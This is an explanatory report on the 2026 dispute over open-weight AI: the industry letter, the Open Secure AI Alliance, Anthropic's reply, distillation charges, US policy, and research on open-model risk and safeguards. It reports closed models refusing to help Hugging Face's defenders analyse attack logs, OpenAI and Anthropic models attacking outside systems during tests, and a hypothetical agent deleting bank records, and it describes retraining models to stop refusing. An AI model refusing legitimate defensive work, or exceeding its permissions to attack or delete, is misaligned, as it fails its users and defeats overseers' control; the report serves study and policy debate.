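| SB 1047, 2024 | The Alliance, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version | Newsom vetoed it |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | IBM and five of the FMF's six members signed; Meta refused | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act still applies to Meta |
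| California working group, 2025 | The Alliance questioned the need for new laws and asked for more support for open source | The group published its final report in June |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | The Alliance's trade association opposed it | Hochul signed an amended version |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic endorsed it | Newsom signed it |

Anthropic's effect on SB 1047 is the easiest to demonstrate, although the bill never became law. The company asked for specific changes in July 2024, several appeared in the bill in August, and Wiener confirmed the connection. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying that the amendments addressed Anthropic's "core concerns".

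Supporters of open models also influenced the bill's text. Wiener said he had made earlier changes for the open-source community, and the final bill reserved a seat for one of its members on a new supervisory board. But he did not name the Alliance, and Meta, Mozilla and many researchers were raising similar objections.

Politicians who had not helped write the bill also took up the open-source argument. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned Wiener that companies might stop releasing models in the state. As evidence, she cited Meta's decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe because of regulations there. Newsom's message does not show that this argument persuaded him.

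The Alliance got much of what it wanted from the NTIA and NIST. But it was one of many groups that commented, and the Federal Trade Commission had spoken favourably of open weights before the NTIA reported, so the Alliance's arguments may have helped without changing the result. The state laws of 2025 show the limits of its influence more clearly. California and New York both passed the kind of law the Alliance had called unnecessary, and SB 53 still defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, although Newsom criticised such thresholds in 2024 and the Association did so in 2025.

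## What happened when open-weight policy split the industry in July 2026?

The Trump administration endorsed open models in July 2025, but some of its officials were already looking for ways to keep Chinese ones out of American companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas that they considered that year:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access to their models without a licence.
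- The department could also restrict Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains, and it circulated draft rules for this.
- The White House could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office could publish a warning to discourage companies from using the models.

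Officials who did not want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four. Some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the following summer. On 14 July 2026 a senior White House official signalled that the administration might still act on Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

### Kimi K3 and the distillation charge

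Two days later Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. In blind comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (writing the visible part of a website or application). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. K3 came third in the world in another ranking, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Sol.

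Moonshot charged about $12 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) for K3. That was well below the price of the best American models but close to Anthropic's mid-range prices, so K3 stood out more for its quality than its price. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised.

The launch revived the plans to restrict Chinese models. Axios' sources described procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that used the models, but did not expect an outright ban. On 19 July David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that leading labs or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source was anonymous,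 and the report did not name the labs.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the alleged target was Claude Fable 5. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

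Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that sanctions or a place on the Entity List were possible if the government confirmed the theft. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open Sources Kimi K3 as US China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026) reports that the ministry also complained of "AI hegemony". According to CSET's annotated translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

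### Closed models refuse to help Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the models. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial closed models to help analyse the attack logs. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on their own servers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that GLM 5.2 answered their questions and recommended defences.

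Supporters of open weights now had a concrete case, because closed models had refused to help a legitimate user in an emergency and the attack itself had come from a closed developer's tests. But safeguards had caused the refusals, and closed developers could fix much of the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version. A victim would still have to send its logs to another company, which Hugging Face avoided by using its own machines. The incident was also awkward for anyone who wanted American companies to avoid Chinese models, since Zhipu was already on the Entity List.

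### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 organisations led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter to policymakers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in the first post on his new personal X account. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that the signatories wrote about American leadership and mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The timing nevertheless left little doubt that they were worried about restrictions prompted by Moonshot's Kimi.

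The text, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), contains four main arguments:

- **Access.** Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying a leading lab's prices for every task.
- **Competition.** When many organisations can adapt a model, developers have more rivals, and so do companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications.
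- **Control.** Customers can keep their data on their own systems and avoid depending on one supplier.
- **Security.** More people can look for faults in an open model, and defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. Relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

The signatories asked the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also asked it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but did not ask for any limit on closed ones.

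The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that prohibition was the wrong response, and that protections should address "real and demonstrated harms".

This is the weakest part of the signatories' case. If nobody can recall a model, a rule that applies only after it causes harm will come too late for that model, though it may help with the next one. The signatories supported red teaming and rigorous evaluation, but they did not propose requiring developers to do either before release. They also did not say what should happen to an open model that gave attackers serious help.

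#### The passage on distillation

Two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, the letter's signatories asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. They described distillation as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern, and said the government should address it with targeted legal and commercial measures. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called the support for distillation the one surprising part of the letter.

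The signatories did not say when it is acceptable to train one model on another's answers. It is clearly acceptable for a company to train a small model on the answers of its own large one, and probably unacceptable for it to use thousands of false accounts to copy a competitor's model. The difficult case is a paying customer that breaks a contract by training on the answers it has bought. Meta, one of the first signatories, had itself forbidden such training in its Llama 2 licence.

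#### Who signed, and when

The letter's list of signatories grew more than tenfold in ten days. The longest dated list is in Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 | Nvidia |
| 27 July | 76 | Cybersecurity Dive |
| 28 July | 132 | Caixin Global |
| 2 August | 235 | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | Microsoft |

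Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the first 25 signatories. Although Google and OpenAI mostly offer closed models and at first stayed out, both signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported. Amazon had signed by 28 July. Later signatories included many companies that mainly use AI rather than develop it, such as Spotify and Comcast.

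All the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) except Anthropic, five of the six, had therefore signed a defence of open weights. Signing did not commit a company to releasing anything, so OpenAI could support the letter and keep its best models closed. The long list of signatories is good evidence that few technology companies wanted a ban, but weaker evidence that they agreed on an alternative.

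### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance (OSAA) on 27 July. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the AI Alliance and has the narrower purpose of building open tools that protect software and AI agents from attack. In Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the founders wrote that the world "needs both closed and open models". Their main example was the Hugging Face incident, where they said GLM 5.2 had helped to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers.

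The founders also made an argument that did not depend on open weights. An AI agent includes a model, a harness (the software that lets the model observe its surroundings and take actions), permissions, logs and guardrails. A company can make an agent safer by, for example, limiting which files it may change, whether the model is open or closed. Closed-model developers could therefore use much of the OSAA's work.

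#### Members and absences

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 organisations at launch, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. By 4 August the OSAA had more than 120 members, including Amazon and Intel. Nvidia kept updating the list in its announcement, which by October named 122 "inaugural partners", including those that had joined after the launch.

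Reporters paid more attention to the companies that were missing. Muncaster (2026) titled his article *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, and Cawley (2026) wrote in the headline of *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that there was "no room for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google". The OSAA invites anyone in industry, research or government to join, although Cawley's wording suggests that the founders shut those companies out. Meta was also missing, even though it had signed the letter on the first day.

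The table shows what the FMF's six members did. The last column gives the position in October.

| FMF member | Signed the letter | Joined the OSAA |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | By 28 July | Yes, by 4 August |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| Google | 25–26 July | No |
| Meta | 24 July | No |
| Microsoft | 24 July | Yes, at the launch |
| OpenAI | 25–26 July | No |

Another criticism was that the OSAA began without a charter. Nvidia's announcement included a mission and a list of software, but did not mention a governing board, a budget or duties for members. A company could join without promising to contribute code, test its products or report an incident. This made it easy to recruit more than 80 organisations in eight days, but it also makes the membership total a poor measure of the work members were doing.

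#### Tools

Members offered tools for different parts of an agent. At the launch, Nvidia published NOOA, a research framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. Hewlett Packard Enterprise pointed to its work on SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let a system verify an agent's identity before giving it access. Microsoft listed MDASH, which uses several specialised agents to find software faults and prove that an attacker could exploit them. SpaceXAI had published the code of its programming agent, Grok Build, and planned to publish the weights of its Grok models.

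More contributions followed on 4 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing permission rules, and a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft added PyRIT, which helps testers look for risks in generative AI. Red Hat offered a project that turns a company's written policies into controls on a running system.

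This is a useful collection, but much of it would exist without the OSAA. Developers could already use PyRIT, Cedar and SPIFFE before July 2026. The same is true of IBM's Docling and the AI Alliance. A coalition can still add value by making such tools work together, which would be a better sign of progress than the number of projects it lists.

#### The SAFE proposal

The OSAA's most original idea was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which it also proposed on 4 August. Staff at Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the text for comment. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, presented the guidelines as a framework for companies that want to deploy AI more safely. The exchange would work in four steps:

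1. An organisation confidentially reports a security incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss.
2. The OSAA analyses the report and tells anyone else whom the problem affects.
3. It compares reports to find controls that keep failing in different organisations.
4. It recommends improvements based on those failures.

Suppose an agent at a bank deletes records because it has inherited an administrator's permissions. The bank might treat this as its own mistake. If a retailer and a hospital reported the same thing, the OSAA could tell all its members to give agents separate, limited permissions. Near misses matter because they reveal the same weakness before it causes harm.

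Open-model supporters had criticised leading labs for keeping safety findings private, yet SAFE would also collect its reports in confidence. This is sensible, because few companies would describe an embarrassing failure if competitors could read about it. The greater problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had incidents to report, had not joined the OSAA. OpenAI's models had caused the incident at Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests. Victims could still report such incidents, but they would know less than the developer about why the model had behaved as it did.

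On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, identified the OSAA as a Linux Foundation project and let organisations enrol through the foundation. This gave the OSAA an organisational base outside Nvidia. SAFE was still a request for comments, and the site presented no findings from incident reports. The OSAA's clearest achievements in its first months were therefore a large membership and a collection of software. There is no firm evidence that the exchange was operating by December.

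### Anthropic's answer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July. Anthropic was by then the most prominent company that had not signed, and Sacks was among those accusing it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In the statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

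Amodei described two fears and argued that a ban would help with neither. His greater fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Whether that government published the weights would not matter, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

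His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they would not reliably follow their developers' intentions. He thought open weights could increase this risk because guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can monitor all the users, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. But a ban on use by American businesses would mostly miss the attackers, since few of them are legitimate American businesses.

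#### Three measures

Amodei proposed three measures in place of a ban:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the controls.
2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

The first two are connected. Amodei argued that developers need more computing power to build better models, and that China cannot make enough advanced chips itself, so it should fall behind without American chips. Distillation makes the chip shortage less limiting, because a developer can use it to come within a few months of the leading models with far fewer chips. Amodei did not think distillation could put China in the lead.

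The third measure was the only one that would apply directly to American developers of open models. Testers would examine models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei spoke favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

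He did not say what should happen to a model that failed. This matters a great deal for open weights, because the same test could allow a closed model's release and prevent an open one's. If both models could give equally serious help with a biological weapon, the closed developer might still pass by blocking dangerous requests and watching for suspicious users, but the open developer cannot rely on either safeguard.

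That would not be a ban on open weights as a category, so Amodei's position is consistent. It could still prevent developers from publishing the most capable open models, which many of the letter's signatories wanted to avoid. Amodei preferred to settle the matter through testing, and mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training methods that might make open models safer.

#### The two claims he rejected

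Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He also agreed that governments should deal with distillation through targeted measures. But he disagreed with the safety claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely in both cases.

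His main example was biology, where an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might be able to prepare a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Software is different because a defender who finds a fault can often fix it and send the fix to millions of computers within days.

The signatories were more cautious than his summary suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Their argument about attackers and defenders concerned cybersecurity, and they did not discuss biology. Both sides could therefore be right about their own examples. But a developer publishes one set of weights for every use, so a model that is useful for network defence and dangerous in biology cannot be released only to network defenders.

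Anthropic's public record supports Amodei's denial. Even SB 1047, which the company cautiously favoured in 2024, did not prohibit open release. But the anonymous claim that labs lobbied for a ban concerns private meetings, so a public statement can neither prove nor disprove it.

### What Washington did

The White House decided in early August to exclude open models from its framework for reviewing AI before release. Companies could voluntarily submit closed models to the government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text, which the White House did not plan to publish, included a statement that nothing in it restricted open models after their release. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that officials were negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly"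 than of Chinese competition.

The security agencies took a firmer line on distillation. In September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies had used intermediaries to hide their identity and get around regional restrictions, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recognises distillation as a legitimate research technique, as the letter's signatories did, but the agencies were much readier to name offenders.

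An advisory carries no penalties, and by 15 October the government had not put any of the accused companies on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile tightened its defences, for example by detecting bulk extraction, closing tens of thousands of accounts and restricting what users could learn about a model's reasoning. It reported that outsiders could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning because of these changes. Sacks suggested that such measures might make government intervention less urgent.

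#### Limits on what the government buys

Congress was considering narrower restrictions. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would bar the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would apply a similar rule to the whole federal government, with exceptions for purposes such as security research.

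Both proposals cover more than the original models. If an American company fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen on its own documents and sold the result under a new name, the Defense Department could not use it. The Senate text also covers models made by distilling or merging the restricted ones. Under the House proposal, a company could lose federal customers for an application because of the model inside it. A private business could still use the same model, as Hugging Face did in July.

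Neither proposal was law in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared committee in the Senate, so Congress still had to agree on a final text. Even a narrow rule could have wider effects, because a company that sells to both the government and private customers may not want to maintain two versions of its software.

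#### Chips and the House investigation

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. They had been able to rent computing power from data centres outside China without importing the chips. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) praises the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

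This rule is close to the first of Amodei's measures, but he was probably not the reason for it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation on 20 November. It began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor programming tool, and was still under way in late July (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The committees found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The companies wanted low prices, near-frontier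 quality and the freedom to customise, and no American open-weight model offered a competitive combination of these.

The committees' chairmen compared the models with the Chinese company Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They thought models could be harder to remove, because a developer can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warned that Chinese developers were changing their licence terms. Some new licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta's Llama 2 licence did in 2023. A company that already has the weights can keep running them, but it may have to pay for the next version.

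Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which the letter's signatories also wanted. The others are to track which models organisations use, share information about threats, penalise illicit extraction, and agree on rules with allies.

Supporters of open weights won the main argument of July, because the government left private companies free to use open models, including Chinese ones. Amodei had not asked the government to end that freedom. On his own three proposals, the government tightened chip controls and publicly condemned distillation, but its review of models before release remained voluntary.

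### The AI Alliance's small part

The AI Alliance was not among the letter's signatories on 3 August, and it is not on Nvidia's later list of OSAA members. It could presumably have signed, since the first 25 signatories included the Linux Foundation and a trade group, the American Innovators Network. At least six of the Alliance's founding members helped start the campaign by signing among those 25: IBM, Meta, Dell, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and ServiceNow.

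Its webinar of 29 July fitted the campaign's message, but there is no sign that it influenced either the companies or the government.

The episode must have been uncomfortable for the Alliance's trade association, which had planned its own public sign-on letters. The most prominent such letter of the year came from Nvidia and Microsoft, which had stayed out of the Alliance's launch in 2023. The OSAA then recruited more than 120 organisations in just over a week, about as many as the Alliance had added in its first 18 months.

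## Do open weights make AI safer or more dangerous?

The dispute of July 2026 rested partly on testable claims. Supporters of open weights say that outsiders find and fix faults in published models, that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers, and that a few closed providers are single points of failure. Critics say nobody can rely on a released model's safeguards or take the model back. To test most of these claims, researchers need to know what people could do before a developer published the weights.

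### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for judging marginal risk, the standard that the AI Alliance recommended to NIST later that year. Their 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, who had both signed Mozilla's statement on openness. The method has six steps:

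1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older technology or closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had made anything more dangerous. The method does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers, so it can't settle whether to release a model.

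#### A cyber case: finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to attackers who use a model to find software flaws automatically. They could be anyone from lone hackers to governments (step 1). Attackers already had automated tools and needed only one usable flaw, while defenders had to fix every one (step 2). Defenders could run the same tools first, protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws (step 3).

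The researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that a closed provider could reliably tell a criminal's request from a security tester's (step 4). Language models could also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems (step 5). The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was low in early 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically (step 6).

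The last assumption now looks doubtful. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever observed. The models were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in April.

Open models have made some of the same progress. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.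 It did much worse on 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did in 20 tasks on average.

K3 can therefore attack a small, badly defended network once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 might fail against a well-protected company. The marginal risk is still probably higher than in 2024, because an attacker can now run a fairly capable agent without a provider monitoring it. The tests do not measure how many attackers do so.

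#### A biological case: OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI supplied much of the evidence on biological risk when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused dangerous requests, but an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves. They assumed a skilled attacker with at least $1 million of computing power who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They trained others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

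In assessing existing risks and defences, Kapoor and colleagues noted that information about dangerous pathogens was already public. Two studies in early 2024 had found that language models were not significantly better than the internet as a source of this information. Getting information may not be an attacker's main obstacle, and if it isn't, the best defences come later in the process.

OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The company had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes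 in laboratory procedures.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was minimal.

OpenAI had not given the rival open models the same extra training. It might have improved them too, so gpt-oss's real lead was probably even smaller than the tests suggested. More serious limitations are that OpenAI was judging its own product, and that a model's answers to questions are only indirect evidence of what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

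Judging models by marginal risk can also allow small increases in risk to add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous, if every developer compares its model with the latest open one. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, guards against this, and OpenAI applied both this limit and a marginal-risk test.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models shows how soon a capability becomes available without a provider's controls. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare.

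Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses another index and finds when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

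CAISI has found larger gaps. Its April test found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch (*DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. In October, Barry gave Epoch AI's estimate of the gap for cybersecurity alone as six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

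| Open model | Ability tested | Months behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 6 | Raschka |

It is unclear whether the cyber gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its latest figure is an improvement for open models. But Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks. K3 solved part of a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

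Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that they do so by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly. Closed labs may also have reached the same scores months earlier with models they had not released.

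### Safeguards in released weights

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards its developer trained into it, mainly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Users can often remove this tendency easily. Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks and didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3's safeguards also did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

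Closed models can also give dangerous answers when someone gets around their safeguards, but their providers can respond. The critics are right about safeguards that developers add after a model has learned something dangerous. Stopping the model from learning it is a more promising idea.

#### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea at the non-profit EleutherAI and AISI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. A program first flagged documents based on suspicious keywords. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In another, for the last stage of training, a small AI model checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering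 used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects but did as well as the other models on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of biological text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards did.

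The filtered models could still use dangerous information that was given to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. An extra safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents. The researchers noted that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much. That is true of simple facts, but a capable model could still help someone understand and apply the document.

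Light filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets before training gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. *Deep Ignorance* used a much stricter filter, but it tested small models on factual questions. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those models. Filtering may also be harder in cybersecurity, because an attacker and an ordinary programmer need much of the same knowledge.

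#### Modular training

A filtered model is also useless to a biologist who needs the missing knowledge for a vaccine. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to make such knowledge removable. Dario Amodei mentioned this work, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in his reply to the July letter.

Researchers gave each layer of a model a large shared part and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, for example, the shared part and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the paper, but the shared part learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete.

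A layer's output is the sum *m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*), where *h* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the shared part and the other *E*s are the modules. The multiplier *m*₁ is always 1. Each module's multiplier is 1 if the developer keeps the module and 0 if the developer removes it. With four modules, one training run produces 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model.

The researchers measured what remained after a deletion by finding how much training an ordinary model needed to do equally well on the subject. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model without the module for one topic did as well on that topic as the ordinary model did after 61% of its training. For a model that had never seen stories on the topic, the figure was 65%. Both figures are high because any story teaches a model how stories work, not because the deletion failed. In later experiments, the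 percentage fell as the models grew.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and required one training run instead of five. Modular training did better when half the data had no subject labels, because filtering then let a lot of sensitive material through. The filtered models reached 85% on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 60% for the modular model. This could matter in practice because huge collections of web pages are hard to label correctly.

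The researchers suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights and keep the full version for vetted users. A developer that wants only a public version could just filter its training data.

But the evidence is preliminary. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and the simulated attacker retrained it on only about 0.5 million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers don't know whether the usual later stages of training would mix the knowledge back in. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so.

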